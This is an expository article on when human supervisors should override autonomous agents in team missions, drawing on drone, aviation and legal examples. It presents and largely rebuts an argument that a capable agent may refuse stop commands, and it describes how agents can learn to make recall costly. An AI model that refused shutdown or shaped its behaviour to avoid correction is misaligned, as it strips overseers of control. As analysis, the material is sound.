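# When a Human Supervisor Should Override an Autonomous Agent in a Team Mission

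## The supervisor's choice when one agent takes a risk for the team

In a supervised team of autonomous agents, machines such as search drones, ground robots or ships carry out one mission largely on their own while a human supervisor watches and has the authority to step in. The supervisor usually has little to decide. The difficult decisions come when one agent does something that looks dangerous but may be necessary for the mission to succeed. The supervisor must then allow the action or replace it, often within minutes and without knowing the full reason for it.

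Researchers place the subject within human-autonomy teaming, which *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines as interdependent work by people and autonomous agents with distinct roles and a shared goal. The teams vary widely in size. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes a system intended to let one operator deploy and monitor up to 250 air and ground vehicles, developed in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Colorado team that sent two wheeled and two legged robots into an underground course for 60 minutes in the final of a DARPA contest simulating search and rescue. The rules allowed one human supervisor, and the team stopped at four robots because a larger fleet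 might have left that person unable to deal with trouble on any one of them.

A mission plan coordinates such a group by jointly assigning tasks, routes and times to all its agents. A central computer may work out the plan in advance, or the agents may settle it among themselves as they go. The Colorado robots did the latter. Each explored independently, and whenever two came within radio range, they exchanged records of where they had been and where they were going next.

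### Approving each action, or watching with power to intervene

A person can supervise such a plan in two ways. With a human in the loop, the agents wait for the person's approval before each key decision. With a human on the loop, the agents decide and act while the person sets goals, watches and intervenes when it seems necessary. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, worked through the difference with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, for a system of drones that search a river for a drowning person. When its camera picks up a possible victim, a drone with little autonomy asks a person to confirm the sighting before following the object. A drone with more autonomy follows it at once and informs the other drones, and the person can confirm or correct the decision afterwards.

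When a supervisor in the loop is distracted, actions wait for approval and the mission slows down, whereas actions go ahead when a supervisor on the loop is distracted, so mistakes can get through. One person can approve every action of a few slow machines, but nobody can do that for 250 vehicles, so supervisors of large teams have to work on the loop. Many systems mix the two arrangements. In the river system, the drones could search freely but needed permission for selected steps, and the supervisor could raise or lower the drones' autonomy during the mission.

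### Why a good plan can put one agent at risk

Individual agents usually have their own safety rules, and one of the most common is a battery limit. Operators of drones that run PX4, an open-source autopilot, can set the battery levels at which the drone issues a warning, flies home or lands, as described in the PX4 manual's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The drone maker DeltaQuad, in *Low Battery Failsafe Trigger*, recommends that owners keep its defaults of 15 per cent for the warning, 10 per cent for the return and 3 per cent for an immediate landing. Under those defaults, a drone that stays out at 8 per cent breaks the rule to return. Staying out is then a locally unsafe action, meaning one that breaks a safety rule or margin when judged from that agent's situation alone.

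A battery threshold does not account for what the other agents need, and sometimes the mission is better off if one drone ignores it. Agrawal and colleagues took an example from discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. If a drone finds the sailor and no other drone or rescue boat is near, the system switches off the drone's automatic return. The drone stays until its battery is empty, then comes down on the water and serves as a floating beacon. The flight fails, but this is a sensible way to mark a person's position in open sea. A human can still switch the automatic return back on.

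The beacon is a special case that someone anticipated, but planning software can routinely produce the same kind of sacrifice. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) describes a planner that gives the whole team one risk budget, Δ. An agent's risk adds up along its route and grows as it passes closer to obstacles. The planner looks for routes that avoid collisions between agents and minimize the team's total route length while keeping its total risk within Δ. It does not require the agents to bear equal shares of that risk.

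Suppose a team of three has a risk budget of 30. Two of the agents can reach their goals with risks of 4 and 5, and the third has to pass a narrow gap with a risk of 18. The total of 27 is within budget, so the plan is acceptable. If each agent had received a fixed allowance of 10, the third could not have passed the gap, and the mission would have failed with much of the budget unused. Parimi and Williams tested fixed equal allowances in simulation, and these never succeeded at any budget size. Their own methods move allowance from agents that do not need it to agents that do. In the more successful version, the software multiplies risk by a weight, and each agent takes the route with the lowest sum of length and weighted risk. The software raises the weight if the team's total risk exceeds the budget, Δ, and lowers it if there is room to spare. An agent whose only safe detour is very long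 therefore takes on a large share of the risk.

On 1,500 simulated problems with teams of five and ten, both versions found routes almost every time once the budget was slightly above the minimum. The risk figures are learned estimates, so the safety of a plan within budget depends on their accuracy. Still, the best plan may require one agent to run a much higher risk than its teammates, and a supervisor who holds every agent to the same margin may make the mission impossible.

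When one agent takes a risk for the team, the supervisor can easily see the risk but not the benefit. A low battery or a small clearance shows up on that agent's display. The benefit, such as a shorter route for another agent or a radio link that stays up, occurs elsewhere and often some minutes later. Even a single robot's reasons can be hidden. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of a rover that sets out for one waypoint and turns towards another. Its operator sees the change of course but has to ask for the reason, which is that a sensor reading suggested an obstacle and the rover has a rule against collisions. In a team, the reason may concern a different agent from the one the supervisor is looking at.

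Better displays help up to a point. The Colorado team's screen showed each robot's current goal and intended path, but only while the robot was within communication range. A supervisor also cannot tell from a path on a map which other robot depends on the one following it.

### What an override can be, and when stopping does harm

An override is any command that replaces what an agent was about to do. It can take several forms:

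- stopping the agent, which for a drone may mean hovering, landing on the spot or flying home;
- redirecting it to another place or task;
- steering it by hand, usually with a joystick and a video picture;
- imposing a new plan, which changes the assignments of several agents at once.

Some interventions fall short of an override. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish direct commands from added information and changed permissions. In one of their scenarios, drones are mapping a burning building when firefighters notice smoke on another side. The firefighters add the observation to the shared data, and the drones rework their own plan. This is not an override, because the drones still choose what to do. Changing a permission is a borderline case. A ban on flying home sets a policy if it applies to next week, but it is effectively an override if the drone is already turning for home.

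In the Colorado run, apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times, for a total of about 18 of the 60 minutes. Two interventions led to new finds: one took a robot through a narrow cave corridor, and the other guided a robot through fog too dense for its software to plan a path. Two more kept robots from wandering out of the course, which Biggie and colleagues call an abundance of caution, since the planner already treated that area as explored. In the fifth, the supervisor tried to walk a legged robot down a flight of stairs but failed after more than three minutes because the radio link kept dropping out. Twenty-two seconds into that attempt, the other legged robot slipped on a wet rock elsewhere in the course, fell, and could not recover. The supervisor could probably not have prevented the fall, but steering one robot by hand means not watching the others,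 even when the override works.

People tend to treat stopping as the safe default, and it often is. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a founding paper on automation in industrial plants and flight decks, recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap, but notes that some processes do not permit it. An aircraft in flight, for example, has to be stabilised because it cannot safely be switched off.

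An aircraft can reach the same point during its takeoff run, at a speed pilots call V1. This is the highest speed from which it can still stop within the distance given in its flight manual. Below roughly 80 to 100 knots, many operators tell crews to abandon the takeoff for any observed failure. Between that speed and V1, crews should stop only for an engine failure or a handling problem. Above V1, they should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. A crew might therefore stop for a warning light but continue if the same light came on a few seconds later.

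Crews sometimes stop too late and for reasons that do not justify stopping. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) collected 135 accidents and serious incidents from 1980 to 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90 per cent of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. In hindsight, 51 per cent of the decisions up to 1993 were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those from 1994 on, after the industry had introduced special training. Training slides hosted by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, give a similar figure, reporting that continuing the takeoff would have avoided 52 per cent of 97 rejected-takeoff accidents and incidents. A large share of the bad outcomes in both collections therefore came from stopping an aircraft that could have flown. Neither collection shows how often a late stop goes wrong, because both leave out late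 stops that ended harmlessly. The FAA, the US regulator, has warned in a safety alert that accidents after a rejected takeoff can be far more serious than accidents on landing.

The reasons that van Es gives will be familiar to anyone who has watched a robot on a screen. The crew hears a bang and feels the aircraft shake. These signals are immediate and alarming, but nothing in the cockpit shows whether the aircraft would fly. At Frankfurt in 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 saw two buzzards over the runway just before such a bang and believed that both left engines were damaged. Only one bird had gone into one engine. The captain stopped from 177 knots, above V1, and had to steer the aircraft off the runway onto soft ground. Manufacturers have since responded partly by suppressing many system warnings during the takeoff run on most modern aircraft, so that a minor fault does not provoke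 a dangerous stop.

A pilot is on board and controls one machine, so the comparison with a drone team is loose. But in both cases, the consequences of stopping depend on how far the action has gone.

### What long monitoring does to a supervisor

A supervisor needs situation awareness to judge whether an action has gone too far. Agrawal and colleagues divide it into the standard three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding why, and projecting what will come next. Noticing that a drone's battery is at 8 per cent is the first level, and most alarms provide only that. Knowing that three other drones are using that drone to communicate is the second, and knowing that those three will be out of danger in six minutes is the third.

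Bainbridge argues that automation itself erodes the other two levels. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, plus the duty to take over when something fails. Manual skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but an unpractised one keeps overshooting and correcting, and then cannot tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings. Yet taking over requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong.

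Operators can lose their knowledge of a system's current state as easily as they lose skill. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from automation at a minute's notice doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge also says that even a highly motivated person can keep their attention on a source of information where very little happens for only about half an hour.

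Her most radical point is that a person cannot properly check a computer's decisions. Companies install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so a person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only ask, at some higher level, whether they look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the human should prefer one decision to another. She writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She was writing about chemical plants, but a plan that balances the risks of ten agents against the lengths of their routes is a similar kind of decision.

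Some of these findings apply to drone teams better than others. The half-hour limit applies to quiet displays, whereas the Colorado supervisor had too many competing tasks and great time pressure. Bainbridge's remedy for failing attention is an automatic alarm, but an alarm on one agent's battery draws attention to that agent's risk and away from its purpose. In defense of the human role, *The ironies of human factors*, a 2025 reply to Bainbridge, argues that specialists too often treat the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate, when few of their own solutions would work without it. The fog in the Colorado run gives this argument some support. The team had not originally planned to give its supervisor live video from the robots, but it reconfigured the network to provide it, and this let a person do what the software could not.

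A supervisor whose trust does not match an agent's performance can make two opposite errors. Over-reliance means leaving the agent to act when it needs correction. Bainbridge observes that operators do not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Under-reliance means refusing to use a system, or constantly correcting it, when it would have done well. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control whenever managers were absent, though she attributes this more to the operators' need to keep their skill and standing than to distrust. To avoid both errors, researchers aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is in the case at hand, and experiments have tested whether explanations help people reach it. An agent with a good overall record can still be unreliable in some conditions. For example, a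 drone that recognises victims well in clear weather may do badly in mist, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a supervisor should then withdraw some of its permissions.

### A worked example: the relay drone above the canyon

The two errors have counterparts in single decisions. An unneeded override replaces an action that was right for the mission, and a missed override allows an action that the supervisor should have stopped. Some recent tests of automated oversight count both. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI model supervises another AI agent doing simulated office work. Before each irreversible action, the model may let the agent proceed or replace that one action, but it may intervene only once per run. The model is told that breaking the work of an agent that would have succeeded and letting an agent make a mistake both count against it.

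An invented case shows how the two errors compare. Four drones are searching a canyon for a missing hiker. Three will fly between the rock walls, out of direct contact with the supervisor, while the fourth hovers above the rim and relays their signals. The fourth drone's battery has dropped below the reserve at which it would normally fly home, but it is staying up. The mission plan may allow for this, leaving the drone enough charge to finish relaying and land. Or the drone may be staying up by mistake, for example because its battery estimate is too high or its return function has failed.

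Let q be the probability that staying up is a mistake. Let M be the loss from a missed override, for instance a drone that drops onto rocks, and U the loss from an unneeded one, which here means a search interrupted for nothing. A correct choice costs nothing. If the supervisor lets the drone stay, the expected loss is q × M. If the supervisor calls it home, the expected loss is (1 − q) × U. Overriding is the better choice when

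q × M > (1 − q) × U, which is the same as q > U / (U + M).

The quantity on the right is the threshold. Suppose M is 100 and U is 25, because the other three drones are waiting outside the canyon and can easily start again later. The threshold is then 25/125, or 0.2. If the supervisor puts the chance of a mistake at 0.3, the expected loss is 30 if the drone stays and 17.5 if it is called home, so the supervisor should call it home.

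Ten minutes later the three drones are deep in the canyon. Recalling the relay now would cut them off in the middle of the search, perhaps for good, so U has risen to 150 and the threshold is 150/250, or 0.6. Even if the battery reading is just as worrying as before and the chance of a mistake is still 0.3, overriding now has an expected loss of 105, against 30 for leaving the drone alone. The mouth of the canyon corresponds to V1. A supervisor who considers only the relay drone will miss this, because that amounts to setting U to zero, which makes the slightest doubt enough to justify a recall.

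The example keeps M fixed, which favors the plan. If the relay runs out of charge while the others depend on it, they lose their link as well, so M should also rise once they are inside. With M at 250 and U at 150, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.375. That is still above 0.3, but by much less, and a slightly more worried supervisor ought to act.

The form of the override also matters because each form has its own U. In the river-rescue system of Agrawal and colleagues, a drone that runs low on power during a critical task first looks for a replacement among the other drones, and a human can make or change that choice. Suppose the canyon team has a spare drone that could take over the relay, and an unnecessary swap would mean a loss of 40. The threshold for the swap is then 40/140, or about 0.29, so a doubt of 0.3 is just enough to justify it, even with the others deep inside the canyon.

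| Situation, with q = 0.3 | U | M | Threshold | Expected loss if the drone stays | Expected loss with the override | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall before the others enter | 25 | 100 | 0.20 | 30 | 17.5 | Override |
| Recall after they enter | 150 | 100 | 0.60 | 30 | 105 | Let it stay |
| Recall after they enter, with a higher M | 150 | 250 | 0.375 | 75 | 105 | Let it stay |
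| Swap in a spare after they enter | 40 | 100 | 0.29 | 30 | 28 | Override |

The rule is ordinary decision theory, and other fields have long used similar rules. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses the same quantities (the prior probability of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms, and the loss from each) to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Doctors have a third option, ordering a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test in between.

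The supervisor's test is to ask the drone for an explanation. Before the others enter, with q at 0.3 and U at 25, the best uninformed choice is to recall the drone, at an average loss of 17.5. A perfect explanation would reveal whether staying up is a mistake, so the supervisor would always choose correctly and the loss would drop to zero. That makes the explanation worth up to 17.5. If each minute of waiting adds 2.5 to the loss, waiting for it is justified for up to seven minutes. After the others have entered, with U at 150 and M back at 100, the best uninformed choice is to let the drone stay, at an average loss of 30, so a perfect explanation is worth up to 30.

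If asking for an explanation adds a fixed loss, the supervisor has two thresholds, as the doctor does. With a loss of 5 for asking and U at 25, the supervisor should let the drone stay without asking when q is below 0.05, recall it without asking when q is above 0.8, and ask everywhere in between. This wide band assumes a perfect explanation. If the explanation instead correctly identifies mistakes eight times in ten, and sound actions equally often, a supervisor who follows it when q is 0.3 has an average loss of 9.5, before adding the loss from asking. The explanation's value therefore falls from 17.5 to 8. At six times in ten it has no value, because even after a reassuring answer the chance of a mistake would be 0.22, still above the threshold of 0.2, and the supervisor would recall the drone whatever the answer was.

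Some teams perform better if the supervisor delays a new command, a property that researchers call neglect benevolence. In the canyon, though, the battery is draining, so the right choice may change from one minute to the next.

The arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are rarely known. Few teams have flown enough comparable missions to estimate q, and even accident investigations do not always settle the matter afterwards; van Es had to leave some of the rejected takeoffs unclassified. U and M are no easier to estimate, because they require weighing the price of a drone against a missing hiker's chances, and because U depends on what the rest of the team is doing at that moment. There are four competing views on who should make the estimates. The first leaves them to the supervisor on the spot, who must be able to stop any agent at any time. The second relies on the planner's knowledge of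 how an interruption would affect agents that depend on each other, and would protect a coordinated manoeuvre from interruption until it is complete. The third relies on the agent, which has the most direct information about its own condition and could judge when to ask for help and when to refuse a command. Under the fourth, designers and commanders make the estimates before the mission and write them into limits within which the agents may act without asking.

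## The view that a supervisor must be able to stop any agent at any time

On this view, a supervisor must always have a stop command available, and every agent must always obey it, whatever the mission plan predicts. The benefit of a locally unsafe action is only an estimate by the agent or its planner, and the fault that makes the action dangerous can also make it look worthwhile. In the canyon, a relay drone that overestimates its battery charge will stay up too long while reporting that it has charge to spare. Checking its reasoning against its own data will not expose the error, but a stop command works before anyone has found the cause. The view does not depend on supervisors usually being right.

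The supervisor also has to answer for the result, and it is hard to hold someone accountable for an action they saw coming but could not prevent.

### Automation that fought its crew

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are the standard example of the danger of automation that a person cannot easily overrule. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading and MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The crashes killed 346 people.

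On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system called MCAS could push the nose down while the pilots were trying to raise it. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a tug-of-war between competing plans, which the designers had given the system no means to detect or resolve. The pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the control column, but MCAS acted again about five seconds after they released it. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the Lion Air crew had countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

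The crew could override MCAS with two switches between the pilots' seats that cut power to the motor it used. The same Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also used them, following instructions issued after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the backup wheel by hand. The motor's power came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. In the redesign that regulators approved in 2020, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can always be overpowered by the pilots pulling back.

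An override therefore has to hold until the person releases it. If a drone's planner reissues the old route a few seconds after a supervisor redirects the drone, the supervisor is in much the same position as the Lion Air crew. The supervisor also has to know which command removes the automation, and that command has to work in the state the machine has reached by then. Because MCAS was malfunctioning, the crashes show the harm of a missed override but not how often people would stop a sound action. The case is also weaker evidence that a supervisor must be able to stop an agent entirely, since the successful crew disabled one function and kept flying.

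### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) used a simple mathematical model to study when a machine that pursues a goal has reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows how good the action is, which the robot can only estimate using probabilities.

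Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. Acting alone yields

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

on average. If the robot defers to a faultless human, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better by leaving the decision to the human, even though it cares only about the outcome. Its reason for deferring is its own uncertainty. If it were certain that the action was good, the human could add nothing.

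Real supervisors make mistakes. Let e be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, whichever kind of action it is. Deferring then yields

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This falls to 1, the value of acting alone, when e = 6/13, or about 0.46, so in this example a supervisor who is wrong 40% of the time is still worth consulting.

A single error rate hides the difference between unneeded and missed overrides. With u for the share of good actions that the supervisor stops and m for the share of bad ones that the supervisor allows, the average is 7 − 7u − 6m. Some invented supervisors show how much the pattern of errors matters:

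| Supervisor | Good actions stopped (u) | Bad actions allowed (m) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Wrong one time in five | 20% | 20% | 4.4 |
| Nervous | 50% | 10% | 2.9 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The nervous supervisor stops half of all sound actions and still improves on the robot acting alone, while the supervisor who approves everything has no effect on the outcome.

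The same arithmetic can be used to argue against the view. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.7 to 0.95, acting alone is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so deferring is worse once e exceeds about 0.095. A more capable agent should apparently tolerate far fewer human mistakes, so some designers would let an agent refuse a command it judges harmful.

Supporters of the always-obeyed override reply that the 0.95 is the agent's own estimate. Suppose the true probability is still 0.7 and the supervisor is wrong one time in five. The overconfident agent calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring 7.4, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 1 and deferring 4.4. The agent has used the faulty estimate twice, first to choose the action and then to decide that nobody needed to check it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes this point formally,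 with examples in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of what people value removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey suggests making obedience depend on one small module that engineers can verify, so that it doesn't require all of the agent's reasoning to be correct.

Switching an agent off is also harmless in the game, but in a team it often isn't. Suppose stopping this action halfway has a value of −15, whether the action was good or bad, because other agents are relying on it. Deferring to a faultless supervisor is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, and each percentage point of human error lowers this value by 0.19. The break-even error rate drops from 46 per cent to about 8. If stopping has a value of −20, the same as the bad outcome itself, even a faultless supervisor adds no value. At Überlingen in 2002, a controller's instruction to one of two aircraft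 on crossing paths contributed to their collision. As in the canyon, the argument for stopping is strongest early in an action, or when the override leaves the other agents safe.

### How interruptions can distort what agents learn

Frequent overrides can change the later behavior of an agent that learns from experience. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more of a numerical reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more. When it rains, a human stops the robot and brings it in to keep it dry. In an illustration with invented figures, fetching earns 10, sorting earns 6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. If it rains half the time, going out earns 5 on average, which is less than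 sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, rather than as a fact about the world. An algorithm is safely interruptible if it still ends up learning the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates of each action's value. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates this value as the reward the action brings plus the value of the best available next action, even if a human prevents the agent from taking that next action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action that actually occurs, so forced actions affect its estimates. It becomes safely interruptible if the update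 uses the action the agent would have chosen itself.

The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action, including those a human would usually interrupt, because otherwise it cannot learn what they are worth. An interruption therefore takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards certainty as learning proceeds. This is hard to reconcile with the demand that agents always obey. Developers can do this part of the training in simulation, where an ignored stop command harms nobody, but the agent then learns about the danger only as the simulator represents it.

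In a team, agents can also learn from one another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui, Hendrikx and Maurer, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but is afraid to brake when the other car is close behind. The rear car gets a small penalty for following too closely and a larger reward for arriving sooner, so it learns to tailgate. The front passenger is then too afraid to brake, even though the brake still works.

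Similarly, if recalls reduce the reward, the canyon drone team may learn to send the other three drones in early, only because the supervisor will not recall the relay once they depend on it. Every drone would still obey a stop command, so testing whether they obey would not reveal the problem.

The way to remove the distortion depends on what each agent can observe. If every agent sees the actions of all the others, El Mhamdi and colleagues show that two conditions are enough. Interruptions must leave the agents able to explore every combination of situation and action, and the rule for updating estimates must not depend on whether an interruption occurred. For agents that see only their own actions and rewards, these conditions are not enough, because a teammate's interruption looks like a change in the world. The solution is for an interrupted agent to signal the interruption and for every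 agent to discard that moment from its learning data. In the field, this requires a radio link or a complete log. Without the log, an agent that was out of range, as robots underground often are, would keep the misleading data. These measures are unnecessary for agents whose software stays fixed, unless developers use the mission records to train the next version.

### A person to answer for the result

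Many defenders of human control care at least as much about responsibility as about outcomes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all indicated an enemy in the same direction. Ramos authorised his soldiers to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

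Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because software computes probabilities and cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. The story is poor evidence that people judge better, since an experienced officer with several consistent sources got it wrong. Ramos grants that an AI system that flagged contradictions between the sources might have prevented the mistake. The story does show a person who could be asked for reasons and who accepted the blame, which nobody can ask of a planner.

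*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, describes what happens when no supervisor can stop the agents. After a harmful decision, designers can say that they built only an early framework, data scientists that they chose the best metrics, testers that the system met its requirements, managers that they took expert advice, and operators that the system acted on its own. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A supervisor with a working stop command seems to close it, because a specific person could have prevented the harm.

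### What the rules now require

European law comes fairly close to this view. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that dispatch emergency services or sort emergency patients by urgency. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the date from which providers of high-risk systems must comply, but did not change this article's wording.

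Two phrases weaken the duty. Providers must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue that some moments are unsuitable for a stop. The second phrase, "safe state", is harder to define for a team than for one machine. Landing may be safe for the relay drone but dangerous for the three that depend on it. If the whole team counts as one system, a stop button that grounds the relay while the others are in the canyon arguably fails the requirement.

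The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes. In the United States, the main text on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department must be able to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

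These provisions do not give supervisors a universal veto. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without further human action, usually after senior officials have approved them before development and again before fielding. Some weapons supervised by an operator are exempt from that review, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The exemption treats supervision as a safeguard when the supervisor has the least time to intervene. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, such as an ordinary search drone.

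The directive's wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the January 2023 version is still the latest known to be public. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", which could mean a stop command or something much slower. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. This settles whose stop command the agent must obey, which the simple form of the view leaves open.

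Critics fear that the update will weaken human control. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits the judgement of commanders and operators. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had already "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement, although the directive still contains it. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would write that requirement into law and add a duty to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI. Other governments use different words. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to appropriate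 judgement and care.

*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". This general aim does not specify how a model should respond to a particular stop command.

### When a veto gives no real control

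Longo strongly objects that a stop button can satisfy a rule without giving anyone control. Citing Sterz and colleagues, he says effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The 737 MAX crews lacked the knowledge or the power even though they were at the controls. The Lion Air pilots had switches that would have ended their struggle with the aircraft, but nobody had told them what was causing it. The Ethiopian pilots knew which switches to use, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to recover.

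A supervisor of 250 vehicles can fail the knowledge condition even when the equipment works. The law may guarantee a stop command for each vehicle, but the supervisor cannot know what each one is doing or which others depend on it. Longo warns that such a supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the person nearest the system who takes the blame for failures that a whole organisation produced. The responsibility gap then appears closed because investigators can name someone to blame.

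Formal oversight may even make matters worse. Longo describes how a legal principle becomes a company procedure, which then becomes an on-screen prompt that the operator has to confirm. Under time pressure, people may confirm by habit. An operator who does this is like the supervisor in the off-switch game who approves everything. The operator adds nothing to the result but can now be blamed for it. An explanation does not help an operator who has no practical way to check it or act on it.

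Longo prefers the standard of meaningful human control, which he treats as a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines. Following the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, he sets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons that matter to the people responsible, including reasons that change during a mission. A relay drone fails this condition if it stays up for a search after the hiker has been found. The second, tracing, requires at least one person or institution to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to take responsibility for the result. No one meets this condition if nobody knew that the planner could drain a relay's battery for the sake of the others.

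By this standard, a drone swarm can navigate, map and search by itself while people decide on rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders and exceptional cases. Longo also holds engineers responsible for an interface that shows uncertainty accurately, mission commanders for the goals and the level of risk, operators for when they intervene, and the organisation for training and procedures.

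The review draws on arguments and earlier studies, with no new experiment, so it cannot show how often a veto is merely nominal. Someone who believes a supervisor must always be able to stop an agent can accept nearly all of it. Bad information is a reason to improve the display or give each supervisor fewer agents, and removing the stop command would do neither. When something fails in a way that no designer foresaw, a person with a crude stop command and incomplete information may be the only remaining safeguard.

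A defender of this view must still give up the idea that the stop command settles who is to blame. Longo recommends that mission logs record people's reasons at the time as well as the outcome. Without that record, a supervisor who recalls a drone over a reasonable concern about its battery looks foolish if the battery turns out to be fine, and may hesitate before the next recall.

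## The view that a coordinated manoeuvre should not be interrupted

A stop command usually goes to one agent, but it can endanger another. In a coordinated manoeuvre, each agent's action is safe only if the others carry out theirs. Suppose the spare drone in the canyon mission is taking over from the relay above the rim. The relay starts for home because the spare is about to arrive. If a supervisor sees the spare closing fast on another drone and stops the spare, the command protects it, but the three drones between the rock walls lose their link.

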